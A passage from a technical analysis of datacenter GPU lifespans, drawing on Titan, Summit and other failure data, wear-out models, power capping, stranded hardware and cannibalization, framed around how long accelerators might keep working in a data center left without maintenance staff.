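Each of Titan's 200 cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs. Cold air entered at the bottom and warmed as it rose. GPUs lasted longest in the bottom cage and shortest in the top one. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper that tests a neural network on the same data, finds the same order for both kinds of failure. Cabinets near a wall did worse than those near open space, probably also because of warmer air.

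Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads survival rates off a graph by Ostrouchov and colleagues. In the bottom cage, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions and a little over 60% in the worst. Goedecke uses the bottom cage because the GPUs there were properly cooled. This is reasonable for estimating how long GPUs can last, but less suitable for forecasting survival in real data centers, where some GPUs are always in warm spots.

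Even within one cage, the share of GPUs that had failed by year six ranged from less than 10% to nearly 40%. The temperature explanation is less certain here because, although Min et al. and Goedecke agree on which positions lasted longest, they disagree about whether those were the upper or lower ones.

### How much Titan depended on replacements

Titan, a GPU system, ran for almost seven years, until August 2019, but many of its GPUs were replaced during that time. It used more than 30,000 GPUs in total, though it had room for fewer than 19,000 at once.

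Titan's availability figures don't reflect its GPU failures. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's operational assessment for 2016, scheduled availability rose from 99.41% in 2015 to 99.64% in 2016. Availability rose even though 2016 was Titan's worst year for GPU failures, because technicians kept installing new GPUs.

Those GPUs were hard to get, even with Nvidia's help, because Nvidia had stopped making the K20X and had not planned for so many failures. At first Oak Ridge could replace only part of the fleet, and it took until July 2017 to find or manufacture enough GPUs for 9,500 replacements.

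Without replacements, Titan would probably have had about half its GPUs left by 2019. At the peak failure rate of 23% a year, a fleet loses about half its GPUs in three years, which is roughly the time from the peak to the shutdown. This estimate is crude because the rate might have kept rising as the GPUs aged, or fallen once the most vulnerable ones had failed.

Another of Oak Ridge's measures would work without staff on site. Zimmer and colleagues reordered the list that Titan's software used to assign nodes, so that big jobs got the more reliable GPUs. They calculated that a job on 4,000 nodes would run for an average of 11 hours between failures on the original GPUs and 57 hours on the replacements. An AI system could assign its accelerators the same way for as long as some of them remained reliable.

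### Summit's GPUs at the age when Titan's failed

Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, had about 27,700 Nvidia V100 GPUs. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding et al., 2024) analyzed Summit's error logs from January 2020 to May 2022 and found 295 uncorrectable memory errors on 112 GPUs, so about 0.17% of the GPUs were affected per year. Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of the 33 GPUs that had more than one such error.

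The number of these errors per month showed no upward trend, even though the oldest GPUs were about four years old by the end, past the age at which Titan's failures peaked. If V100s wore out with the same exponent of 5 and a typical life of ten years, about 1.3% of four-year-old GPUs would wear out each year, or about 30 a month on Summit. The logs contain only about ten uncorrectable memory errors a month. So either V100s typically last longer than ten years, or they wear out in some way that doesn't cause memory errors. A count of all the GPUs that Oak Ridge replaced would show which is true, but Oles and colleagues don't give one.

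Another type of error in the same logs, a failed attempt to retire bad memory, became much more common, but probably not because of wear-out. There were 170 times as many of these failures over the whole period as in 2020 alone. The increase began just after an update to Summit's operating system, nearly all of it was on GPUs with no uncorrectable memory errors, and a handful of users' programs accounted for 97% of it.

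The findings on heat also differ between Summit and Titan. On Summit, Oles and colleagues found no significant link between memory errors and high temperatures, but errors were more common on GPUs that had worked harder over their lives, and after large swings in power consumption. They compare the effect of lifetime workload to a car's odometer, which suggests that AI chips that run hard all the time would wear faster.

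Worn-out GPUs were not the reason Summit was shut down. Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* reports that the laboratory had planned to shut it down at the start of 2024 but kept it running because scientists still found it useful. Summit ran for almost six years, but the published error counts cover less than half of that time and exclude its last two and a half years.

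### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

People arguing about the AI industry's finances sometimes cite a much shorter lifespan for data-center GPUs, one to three years under load. Goedecke traced this figure to an article in the technology magazine Tom's Hardware, which quotes a post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor. The post quotes an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who guessed that with one or two years of constantly high utilization, "the lifespan will be three years at most".

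Goedecke suspects that the quotation comes from a paid interview with Tegus, a company that sells investors access to industry insiders. Paid interviewees have a reason to sound confident. Goedecke also points out that an architect who knew Google's actual failure rates could have given them.

If the claim means that half the GPUs die within three years, the average annual failure rate would have to be 23%, as high as Titan's at its peak. Even if every GPU and memory interruption in Meta's Llama 3 run had destroyed a GPU, 76% of the GPUs would survive three years. The claim could therefore be true only if GPUs began to wear out very early. Delta's A100s showed no sign of that, and rarely needed replacing in two and a half years. However, those GPUs were only about half utilized, and the architect was talking about high utilization. No one has published a replacement count for GPUs that trained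 language models at full load for three years.

### What operators say about their old chips

The companies that own the most accelerators say their chips last much longer. Goedecke mentions Google's public claim that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization". In February 2026, the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the oldest were then about six years old and the youngest about two.

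These statements show that some accelerators can work for eight years, but they are weak evidence about what share of them do. Google's claim covers only the TPUs that survived, so it would still be true if Google had installed 10,000 TPUs eight years ago and 9,500 had died. The AWS claim is about servers, and a server would count as never retired even if technicians had replaced all eight of its GPUs. Goedecke adds that AWS might have a stock of unused A100s to swap in.

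Cloud companies also have an interest in long lifespan estimates, because they rent out old chips and have spent enormous sums on new ones that investors want paid back over many years. People who think the AI boom is a bubble have an interest in shorter estimates, which make the spending look worse.

An anecdote that gives the share of GPUs that failed is more useful, even from a less authoritative source. Goedecke cites a commenter on the website Hacker News who said that an academic GPU cluster had lasted six years with fewer than 20% of its GPUs failing. At a constant rate, that is at most 3.7% a year. Nobody has verified the claim, but this upper limit is within a factor of two of the central rate of 2% in the last section.

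### Service life, depreciation and software support

Many quoted lifetimes are depreciation periods rather than estimates of when the hardware will wear out. *Depreciation* is the accounting practice of spreading a machine's cost over the years a company expects to use it. If a company depreciates a $30,000 accelerator over six years, its value in the accounts falls by $5,000 a year and reaches zero at the end of the sixth. The accelerator itself may fail in the second year or work until the twelfth. When companies choose the period, they consider both expected wear and how soon they will want something better.

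A chip can stop being profitable while it still works perfectly. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A company that is short of electricity would do better to scrap its A100s and use the power for B100s. If no new chips were coming, it would make sense to run the A100s until they broke. Retirement ages in today's industry therefore underestimate how long chips can last, at least where owners threw out working ones.

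Software support can also end early, when the manufacturer stops releasing new drivers and security fixes for an old model. New programs may no longer run on it, but the end of support doesn't stop installed programs and drivers from working, so an operator content with its existing software would lose nothing at first.

### The racks installed in 2025 and 2026

Accelerators installed in 2025 are less than two years old in December 2026, so nobody has observed their later life. Records from older machines may not apply to them, because the new machines use much more power per GPU. The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer* gives Titan's normal consumption as 5 to 6 megawatts, or about 0.3 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of everything else. The equivalent figure is about 0.5 kilowatts for Summit, a 13-megawatt system, and nearly 2 kilowatts for Fairwater.

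Liquid cooling may make up for some of this. It keeps the processor and its memory cool, but Titan's weak point was a resistor, and the small parts around the processor now carry much larger currents. Newer GPUs will also have bigger swings in power, which matters if the link that Oles and colleagues found between these swings and memory errors still holds. It is also unclear which part will wear out first. If it is a shared part, such as a connector or a pump that serves a whole rack, many accelerators would become unusable at once.

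### Three assumptions about wear-out

An estimate that goes beyond five years has to assume something about how parts wear out, even with data this poor. The table below uses an exponent of 5, as on Titan, and typical lives of 7, 12 and 20 years, where the typical life is the time by which 63% of the parts have worn out. It combines these with the three constant failure rates from the last section.

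The short-life estimate of 7 years matches how long GPUs lasted in the warmer positions of Titan's bottom cage. Those in the top cage had even shorter lives. The central estimate of 12 years is a guess. Summit's flat error counts suggest it should not be much lower, and no evidence rules out a higher figure. The long-life estimate of 20 years assumes that GPUs have no weak part like Titan's resistor.

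| Case | Annual failure rate | Typical life | Working at age 5 | Age 8 | Age 10 | Age 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | 0.5% | 20 years | 97% | 95% | 92% | 73% |
| Central | 2% | 12 years | 89% | 75% | 55% | 4% |
| Pessimistic | 9% | 7 years | 53% | 7% | under 1% | 0% |

At age five, the cases differ mainly because they assume different constant failure rates. By age ten, the wear-out assumption matters more, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

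The table uses the age of the accelerators, not the time since people left. In the central case, 86% of accelerators that were brand-new when maintenance stopped would still work six years later, compared with 60% of those that were already four years old and still working when it stopped.

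## Estimating what cooler, slower or less frequent running adds

*Derating* means running equipment below its rated power, speed or temperature. An operator who can't get new accelerators might try it to make the existing ones last longer. Titan's GPUs lasted longest in the coolest positions. How much life this adds depends on what is wearing out. Heat speeds up some aging processes and voltage or current speeds up others, while solder wears out mainly from repeated heating and cooling.

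### Four ways a chip wears out

*Electromigration* is the slow drift of metal atoms in a chip's wiring. The current pushes them along until a gap opens in a wire or a bulge touches the next one. The standard model is Black's equation, which Blish and Durrant (2000), in *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, give as

TF = A × (J − Jcrit)^(−N) × exp(Ea / kT)

TF is the time to failure, J is the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area, and Jcrit is the threshold below which the wire doesn't fail. T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A depends on the material. The activation energy Ea, measured in electronvolts (eV), sets how strongly the process responds to temperature. The exponent N is usually 1 or 2, so well above the threshold, 20% less current makes the wire last 1.25 to 1.6 times as long.

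*Dielectric breakdown* destroys the thin insulating layer that separates a transistor's control electrode from the silicon. The electric field E across the layer gradually breaks chemical bonds until a conducting path forms:

TF = A × exp(−γE) × exp(Ea / kT)

γ is about 3 when the field E is in millions of volts per centimeter. Starting from a field of 4, a 10% lower voltage makes the insulating layer last 3.3 times as long. Modern chips have thinner insulation than the model was built for, so this figure is only a rough guide to the effect of voltage.

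*Threshold drift* makes transistors slower. The voltage needed to switch a transistor on rises with use. One cause is bias temperature instability, in which charge gets trapped in the insulation while the voltage is on. Part of this damage reverses when the voltage is off. The other cause is hot-carrier injection, which does permanent damage as the transistor switches.

Some chips compensate for the drift by raising their voltage, which makes them age faster. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten years of this. The voltage rose from 0.90 to 1.02 volts, and the thresholds of the two transistor types drifted by 105 and 85 millivolts, compared with 73 and 46 when the voltage was held at 0.90. Most of a language model's operations could run at a constant 0.90 volts if the operator accepted some calculation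 errors, which reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

*Solder fatigue* comes from changes in temperature. A chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts, which strains the solder joints between them. The Coffin–Manson equation gives the number of heating and cooling cycles a joint survives:

Nf = C × (ΔT)^(−q)

ΔT is the size of the temperature swing, and q is 1 to 3 for solder, so halving the swing allows two to eight times as many cycles. *Thermal Cycling Reliability of Hybrid Pixel Sensor Modules* (2025), a study of parts for a particle detector, assumes that a module lasts as long as its weakest joint. A GPU also has many joints, and a single bad one can disable it.

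| Process | Main causes | When the power is off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electromigration | Current, heat | Stops |
| Dielectric breakdown | Voltage, heat | Stops |
| Bias temperature instability | Voltage, heat | Stops and partly heals |
| Hot-carrier injection | Voltage, amount of switching | Stops |
| Solder fatigue | Number and size of temperature swings | Each restart adds a cycle |

### What 20 degrees are worth

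The first two equations have the same temperature term, known as the Arrhenius factor. If nothing but the temperature changes, the rest cancels, and the process slows by

exp[(Ea / k) × (1/Tcool − 1/Thot)]

Cooling a chip from 85°C to 65°C (358 to 338 kelvins) slows a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV by a factor of 3.8. The difference between the reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures is 0.000165, and Ea/k is about 8,120. Their product is 1.34, and exp(1.34) is 3.8. Webber (2014), in *Calculating Useful Lifetimes of Embedded Processors*, calls 0.7 eV a common value for assessing silicon, and his table gives the same ratio.

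The answer changes a lot with the activation energy. The values below are from Blish and Durrant, except for the 0.7.

| Activation energy | Typical use | Slowdown from 85°C to 65°C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 eV | Defects in the insulation | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 eV | Electromigration, low value | 2.6 times |
| 0.7 eV | Common default | 3.8 times |
| 0.9 eV | Electromigration or breakdown, high value | 5.6 times |
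| −0.15 eV | Hot carriers in older chips | 0.75 times (a third faster) |

The last row has a negative value because hot-carrier damage in older chips is worse in the cold. Blish and Durrant mention reports that this reverses below 2.5 volts, and modern processors run at around 1 volt.

Published values differ even for a single process. *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms* (Pecht, 1993) lists activation energies from 0.24 to 2.56 eV for electromigration in aluminum wiring. With these values, cooling by the same 20 degrees would slow electromigration by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 135. These figures don't apply directly to accelerators, because most of their wiring is copper.

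Further cooling helps much less at a site where the chips already run cool. Delta's liquid-cooled A100s averaged 40°C, and at that temperature a 0.7 eV process is already 26 times slower than at 85°C.

### What power caps cost in practice

The easiest way to derate a GPU is to cap its power, which software can do without anyone touching the machine. The GPU then lowers its clock speed and voltage. Built-in thermal throttling can't replace a power cap because it starts only when the cooling can't keep up, and by then the chip is already hot (*ETCInfer*, 2026).

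The largest study, *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024), compared 19,676 jobs run under a 60% power cap with about 103,500 uncapped jobs on an MIT supercomputer with Nvidia V100s. The capped jobs ran 4.8°C cooler on average, but after adjusting for differences between the jobs, the effect was 2.0 to 2.6°C. For jobs that kept the GPU more than 70% busy, it was 2.7 to 5.0°C. These effects are small partly because the average job drew only 70 watts, so the cap often made no difference. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, cooling a GPU from 45°C to 40°C would slow aging by a factor of 1.5.

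Temperatures also fluctuated less in the capped jobs, which should put less strain on the solder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that capping may extend hardware life, but they didn't measure failures.

Tests on single machines show more clearly how much speed is lost. The table adds three papers from 2026. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues) tested H100s, *Where Does the Energy Go?* covers Blackwell GPUs, and *GreenDynaMix* (Lin, Griperay and colleagues) lowered the clock speed to hold a gaming GPU at a target temperature. Some of the percentages are calculated from the papers' figures.

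| GPU and work | Setting | Speed lost | Power saved | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, language model answering | 175 W cap | 5–7% | 26–30% | Zhao and colleagues |
| A100, same work | 150 W cap | 15–22% | 43–49% | Zhao and colleagues |
| H100, matrix multiplication | 500 W cap instead of 700 W | 17% | 29% | Ujeniya and colleagues |
| H100, memory-bound work | 200 W cap | none | about 40% | Ujeniya and colleagues |
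| Blackwell, one reasoning request | 400 W cap | none | about 5% | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
| Blackwell, same work | 300 W cap | 68% | about 29% | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
| RTX 4090, language model answering | Lower clock speed | 10% | 17% | Lin and colleagues |

Moderate power caps slow a GPU only slightly, especially when it spends much of its time waiting for memory, as it often does when a language model generates text. But lowering the cap further can cause a sudden drop in speed. The Blackwell GPUs lost no speed at 400 watts but lost two-thirds of it at 300, so an operator would have to test each type of GPU with each kind of work.

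Lin and colleagues' system is one of the few designed to slow aging. On the RTX 4090, it lowered the average temperature from 60°C to 55°C, then recovered the lost speed by doing some calculations at lower precision, which made the model's text predictions 0.9% worse by a standard measure. They report 25–33% slower aging across three kinds of GPU, but they calculated this from short temperature recordings, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, rather than by observing GPUs wear out.

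### Steady, slow or on and off

Suppose an H100 has to do as much work as it could finish in five years at full speed. At its full power of 700 watts, with coolant at 45°C, it runs at 85°C. The chip's temperature above the coolant is roughly proportional to its power, so at 500 watts it would run at about 74°C, but it would be 17% slower and need six years. Running it at full power but switching it off for a sixth of the time would also take six years.

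For the solder, assume that the joints survive 5,000 swings of 40 degrees. (This number is made up, but the comparison needs one.)

| Policy | Time needed | Heat-driven aging, in years at 85°C | Solder life used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous, 700 W | 5 years | 5.0 | Almost none |
| Continuous, 500 W | 6 years | 2.9 | Almost none |
| 700 W, five days on and one off | 6 years | 5.0 | 7% |
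| 700 W, 50 minutes on and 10 off | Doesn't finish | 0.5 | All of it in 7 months |

The chip ages least per calculation when it runs slowly and steadily. At 500 watts it ages 2.1 times as slowly and needs only 1.2 times as long for the same work. This advantage holds for any activation energy above about 0.2 eV, even ignoring the benefit of a lower voltage. Switching the chip off stops its aging only while it does no work, so it ages as much per calculation as at continuous full load.

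The hourly schedule is probably a little less damaging than the table shows. Solder deforms slowly under strain, so short cycles do less damage than long ones. If the 5,000 cycles were daily, a common correction described by Blish and Durrant would extend the joints' life on the hourly schedule to about 20 months, which is still far too short.

Switching a chip off instead of leaving it idle can extend its life slightly. An idle chip at 50°C ages at about one-twelfth the rate of a chip at full load at 85°C, so a year of idling ages it about as much as a month at full load. But switching off causes a bigger temperature swing. Going from full load to idle cools the chip by 35°C, while going from full load to off cools it by 40°C if the coolant stays warm, or by 60°C if everything falls to 25°C.

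With q = 2 and a chip that would last 12 years at 85°C, switching off is worthwhile if the chip stays off for more than about two days with warm coolant, or about two weeks if everything cools down. This counts 1% of the solder's life as equal to 1% of the chip's. The exact numbers depend on the made-up figure of 5,000 cycles, but the pattern is more general. It makes sense to switch off reserve accelerators for months, but not to switch off working ones between jobs.

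The same approach can protect parts of a server. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (2025) proposes putting unused cores of the server's main processor into a deep idle state, which halts their aging while the other cores keep working.

Nobody seems to have published a field comparison of steady and on/off running for AI accelerators, so all of this rests on the equations.

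### Failures that derating doesn't prevent

Cooling has only a weak effect on failures from manufacturing defects. At the activation energy of 0.3 eV in the table above, running 20 degrees cooler would make defects in the insulation develop 1.8 times more slowly, and a badly soldered joint may fail whatever the chip's average temperature.

Power caps help connectors by lowering the average current, but they miss the worst surges because they respond to averaged measurements. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes power spikes in AI work that rise in less than a millisecond and heat connector contacts, solder joints and the ends of busbars. These spikes also make "continuous" training less steady than it looks. Changing the power settings also can't reseat a GPU that has come loose.

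Cooling can make corrosion worse. In one of Blish and Durrant's corrosion models, for aluminum contacts, cooling the chip from 85°C to 65°C in the same air more than doubles the corrosion rate, because the rise in relative humidity speeds corrosion more than the drop in temperature slows it. Pecht notes that a chip absorbs moisture while it is off and that its own heat dries it when it runs. Reserve accelerators that sit switched off for years would therefore need dry air.

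Running the machines slowly also doesn't delay a software expiry date. If an expired license will stop them in three years, they just get less done before then. The same is true if the electricity is about to fail.

### Why 3.8 times slower doesn't mean 3.8 times longer

JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, estimates a system's failure rate by adding up the rates of the separate failure processes. Suppose 2% of accelerators fail each year, half of them from a process that cooling slows by a factor of 3.8. Cooling would then reduce the annual failure rate to 1% + 1%/3.8, or about 1.3%, which is an improvement by a factor of 1.6.

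The gain is even smaller for wear-out, because the next wear-out process causes failures soon after the first would have. The table below shows the effect of slowing one wear-out process by a factor of 3.8 and leaving everything else unchanged. It starts from the central case in the last section, with a constant failure rate of 2% a year and a typical wear-out life of 12 years, and assumes that every wear-out process has an exponent of 5.

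| Share of wear-out failures due to the slowed process | New typical life | Working at age 10 | At age 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 years | 55% | 4% |
| 50% | 13.8 years | 67% | 16% |
| 90% | 19 years | 79% | 54% |
| 100% | 46 years | 82% | 74% |

Only the last row has a 3.8-fold gain, and it is very unlikely to be right. The silicon may not be the part that limits service life. Webber writes that Texas Instruments designs its industrial processors to last 10 years at 105°C, which by his table would be 33 years at 85°C. Those figures exclude the package around the chip, and chips as advanced as today's accelerators need extra checks. But if an accelerator's silicon lasted that long, slowing its aging would add almost nothing to service life, because a solder joint or a resistor would fail first.

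A reasonable allowance for derating is therefore 15–50% more service life, rather than several times more. The 500-watt cap would achieve about that. It slows heat-driven aging by a factor of 2.1, which gives a typical life of 13.7 years if heat-driven processes cause half of wear-out and 18 years if they cause 90%.

It is less clear whether the cap increases the total amount of computing. At 83% speed, 13.7 years of work equals 11.3 years at full speed, less than the original 12, while the 18 years equal about 15 full-speed years. Ignoring the constant failure rate, the cap increases total work only if heat-driven processes cause more than about 60% of wear-out, or if the work is memory-bound and the cap slows it little or not at all.

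## Counting working chips that become unusable, and what cannibalization recovers

Stranded accelerators still work but are unusable because something they depend on has failed. Running chips cooler does not help them, but technicians could bring some back by *cannibalization*, taking working parts from idle or broken machines to repair others.

### What one failure takes down

The number of working GPUs that a failure makes unusable depends on what the GPUs share. The GPUs in an ordinary eight-GPU server share a motherboard, so all eight stop when it fails. Each GPU often has its own network card, in which case a dead card cuts only one GPU off from the network, and that GPU can still work on jobs that stay inside the server. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks hold their GPUs in 18 trays of four. A fault in one tray may disable only four GPUs, but a leak that forces the operator to shut off the rack's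 coolant supply disables all 72.

Servers have built-in backups for some parts. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical server in Microsoft's Azure cloud with three power supplies, six fans, six SSDs and at least 24 memory modules. The server has only one motherboard and one management controller, the small computer that lets an operator restart the server remotely.

Azure normally takes a server out of use until a technician has replaced every faulty part, so one bad memory module can idle 23 good ones and the rest of the server. Hyrax is software that switches off the bad part and puts the server back to work. In one recent generation of servers, more than 65% of repair tickets were for parts that have backups. In simulations covering six years, Hyrax reduced the number of repairs by 50–60% without reducing the available capacity. Switching off a part requires no physical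 work, so an unattended data center could do the same. But these were ordinary cloud servers rather than AI servers, and a server with a failed motherboard would still be unusable.

Some failures slow GPUs down instead of stopping them. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes how engineers debugging a job on 96 servers found one with a faulty power card. As a protective measure, that server had throttled its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150. A count of working GPUs would include them as if they ran at full speed.

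### How often the other parts fail

The table converts published rates to failures per hundred parts per year. Lyu and colleagues collected the first two from earlier studies. The last two are Alibaba's production figures, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes as monthly rates.

| Part | Source | Failures per hundred parts per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory module | Lyu and colleagues | 0.09 to 1.6 |
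| SSD | Lyu and colleagues | 0.22 to 1.2 |
| Link from a server to its switch | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | 0.7 |
| Switch at the top of a rack | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | 0.6 |

The ranges of failure rates for memory and SSDs matter a lot because each server has so many of these parts. With 24 memory modules and six SSDs per server, the low rates give about 3.5 failures per hundred servers per year and the high rates about 46. Lyu and colleagues use rates near the low end to calculate that 22% of servers will have at least one such failure in six years. However, 22 is the expected number of failures per hundred servers. Some servers have more than one, so the share with at least one is 19%.

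*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, repeats a much higher estimate of the link failure rate, in which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is right (43,800 hours divided by 100,000 links is about 26 minutes), but the five-year lifetime is an assumption. At Alibaba's measured rate, a link would last 146 years on average, and the cluster would have a failure about every 13 hours.

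Network faults cause a fairly similar share of interruptions at different companies. *SHIFT* (2025) cites figures showing that they caused 15.8% of training failures at Alibaba (9.1% from network cards and 6.7% from optical parts) and 8.3% on one type of network at Azure. In Meta's Llama 3 run, switches, cables and network cards caused 42 of the 419 interruptions, or 10%.

Better network design keeps many of these faults from stranding chips. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes four training clusters in which each network card connects to several switches. The clusters had many network failures during training, but very few stopped a job. The weak point was the card's transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light. All the card's connections run through it, so when it glitches, the card loses every port.

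Meta's list for Llama 3 is also the best available guide to how often the other parts inside an AI server fail. Power supplies, SSDs, chassis, expansion boards, CPUs and system memory caused 14 interruptions in 303 server-years, or 4.6 per hundred servers per year. As with the GPUs, some of these failures were probably not permanent.

A reasonable central estimate is that failures of shared parts permanently disable 3% of servers per year, with a low estimate of 1% and a high of 10%. The central estimate is based on the assumption that about two-thirds of Meta's 14 interruptions needed a repair. The high estimate is based on Google's much higher outage rates, discussed below. All three are judgments and exclude failures of the building's power or cooling.

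### Complete servers and usable servers

If GPUs fail independently and a share p of them survives, the share of eight-GPU servers that still have all their GPUs working is p^8, and the share of 72-GPU racks is p^72. The table gives these shares over five years, ignoring failures of shared parts.

| Annual failure rate per GPU | GPUs working | Complete servers of 8 | Complete racks of 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
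| 0.5% | 97.5% | 82% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 90% | 45% | 0.07% |
| 9% | 64% | 2.7% | None |

At a failure rate of 1% a year, a third of the servers have at least one failed GPU after five years, even though 95% of the GPUs still work. The last two columns don't measure computing capacity, though, because a server with seven working GPUs has lost only an eighth of its capacity, unless its software can't run on seven.

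Many programs work best with a particular number of GPUs. If an operator splits a language model across groups of four, for example, 45% of servers can hold two groups after five years at the 2% rate, and nearly all the others can hold one. 72% of the original capacity is then usable, compared with 90% for software that can use any number of GPUs and 45% for software that needs all eight.

Many more large racks stay usable if their software can run with a few failed GPUs. If 2% of GPUs fail each year, only about one 72-GPU rack in 1,300 would have every GPU working after five years, but 76% of racks would have at least 64 working.

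### Why training suffers more than inference

When a model is answering requests, which is called *inference*, each copy of it works independently. An operator running one copy on each of a thousand servers loses 0.1% of capacity when one server fails. A very large model may need a whole rack for each copy, and a failure there stops only that copy, until the software can load it somewhere else.

Large training runs are different because all the processors update one model together. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), a study of Google's TPU v4 supercomputers, explains that a single failed process interrupts the whole run. The operator then restarts from the last saved copy of the model, using only healthy machines. Meta's OPT-175B model, trained on 992 A100s, needed more than 105 restarts, or about one every 14 hours.

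Jobs can restart with little disruption as long as there are healthy machines in reserve. Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5–20% more capacity than their jobs use to keep running through GPU failures. That projection assumes that failed servers are repaired and returned to service. Without repairs, the reserve only shrinks. If each of a server's eight GPUs fails at a rate of 2% a year and its shared parts at 3%, about 19% of complete servers develop a permanent fault each year. A 20% reserve of complete servers would be gone in about a year and a 5% reserve in three months.

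The training run wouldn't have to end there. The operator could continue on fewer servers, or rewrite the software to accept servers with missing or failed chips, though training would take longer. So an estimate of how long training could continue depends as much on how flexible the software is as on the hardware.

### How Google routes around dead machines

Google's TPU v4 system is the best-documented example of a large machine that reorganizes itself after a failure. A full system, called a pod, has 4,096 TPUs in 64 racks. Each rack is a "cube" of 16 machines with four TPUs each, and fixed links join the TPUs within it. Optical circuit switches connect the cubes. Inside each switch, tiny movable mirrors direct light from one fiber to another, so software can change which cubes are directly connected without anyone moving a cable.

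Zu and colleagues give average daily failure rates for the parts. The other columns below are calculated from those rates, assuming the cables are the 6,144 optical links between cubes and switches.

| Part | Number in a pod | Failing per day | Average gap between failures in a pod | Failures per hundred parts per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine with four TPUs | 1,024 | 0.08% | 29 hours | 29 |
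| Cable | 6,144 | 0.005% | 3.3 days | 1.8 |
| Optical switch | 48 | 0.04% | 52 days | 15 |

A program on each machine constantly checks the TPUs and their links. When it finds a serious fault, it alerts Google's scheduling software, which stops the job and picks a different set of cubes. A second program turns the mirrors to connect them. Each machine then runs a short test, and the job resumes from its last saved copy. Google's paper on its Gemini models, which HackerNoon reprints, says that reconfiguration takes around 10 seconds and that Google kept a few standby cubes in each pod.

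In a staffed data center, this approach achieved 99.98% availability, and hardware outages affected only about 1% of training jobs. In Google's older TPU v3 systems, which had fixed connections, a large job needed a block of neighboring machines that were all working at once, and availability fell steeply as jobs approached 1,024 chips.

An unattended pod would fare worse, because a cube leaves the pool when any of its 16 machines fails. The other 15 machines, with 60 healthy TPUs, then can't be used for large jobs. If every machine outage were permanent, half the cubes would be out of the pool after 54 days, with only about 4% of the machines dead. Many outages surely don't need a technician, since Google's repair system starts with automatic diagnosis, but Zu and colleagues don't say how many. If one in ten outages needed a technician, it would take 18 months to lose half the cubes.

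Google also runs jobs smaller than a cube. These need only the fixed links inside the rack, so the stranded TPUs could still run them. An AI system with no technicians could do inference on the incomplete cubes and save the complete ones for training.

Optical switches fail less often, but each failure affects more of the pod because every cube connects to every switch. Software can send data around a missing switch, but the detours slowed Google's nine test workloads by 0.5% to 8.6% (2.6% for a language model). Google computed these detours in advance for one missing switch, and technicians give switch repairs priority. If nobody repaired the switches, a second one would be out within about four months on average.

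### Turning broken servers into whole ones

Rerouting leaves the broken machines where they are. Cannibalization goes further, because it changes which parts have to fail together. A server that nobody touches needs all of its own parts, so the share of complete servers is the product of the survival shares:

untouched = s1 × s2 × s3 × …

where each s is the share of one kind of part still working, and a part that a server needs eight of appears eight times. If technicians can move parts freely between identical servers, they can keep building complete ones until some kind of part runs out:

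pooled = the smallest of s1, s2, s3, …

Take 100 eight-GPU servers that have run for five years without repairs, with GPUs failing at 2% a year. Suppose that each server also needs a motherboard, a power board and a network board, and that each of these fails at 1% a year. (The division into three boards is made up, but it adds up to the central 3%.)

| | Left untouched | After pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
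| Working GPUs | 724 | 724 |
| Servers with all three boards working | 86 | 95 |
| Working GPUs in those servers | 623 | 724 |
| Servers that also have all eight GPUs | 39 | 90 |

Pooling raises usable capacity by 16% for inference that can run on any number of GPUs, and more than doubles it, from 312 GPUs to 720, for a job that needs complete servers. The gain comes entirely from stranded parts. Pooling doesn't repair the 76 dead GPUs, which limits how much cannibalization can recover as more GPUs fail. In the central case from the section on wear-out, 55% of GPUs still work at age ten, so swapping could make at most 55% of servers complete.

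A shortage of one part can make the limit much lower. If the power boards wore out early and only 40 of the 100 still worked, there would be only 40 complete servers, and about 400 good GPUs would be left unused. Something like this could have happened on Titan if the sulfur-sensitive resistor had been on a shared board instead of on the GPU modules. Memory modules are unlikely to run out first, since their failure rate at Azure stayed roughly flat through seven years of service.

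### What gets in the way

Salvaged parts have to match the server they go into. An A100 can't replace an H100, for example, so a data center that has grown over several years has several incompatible pools of parts, each limited by its own scarcest part. Ten small pools will usually yield fewer complete servers than one pool of the same total size, because surplus motherboards in one can't make up for a shortage in another.

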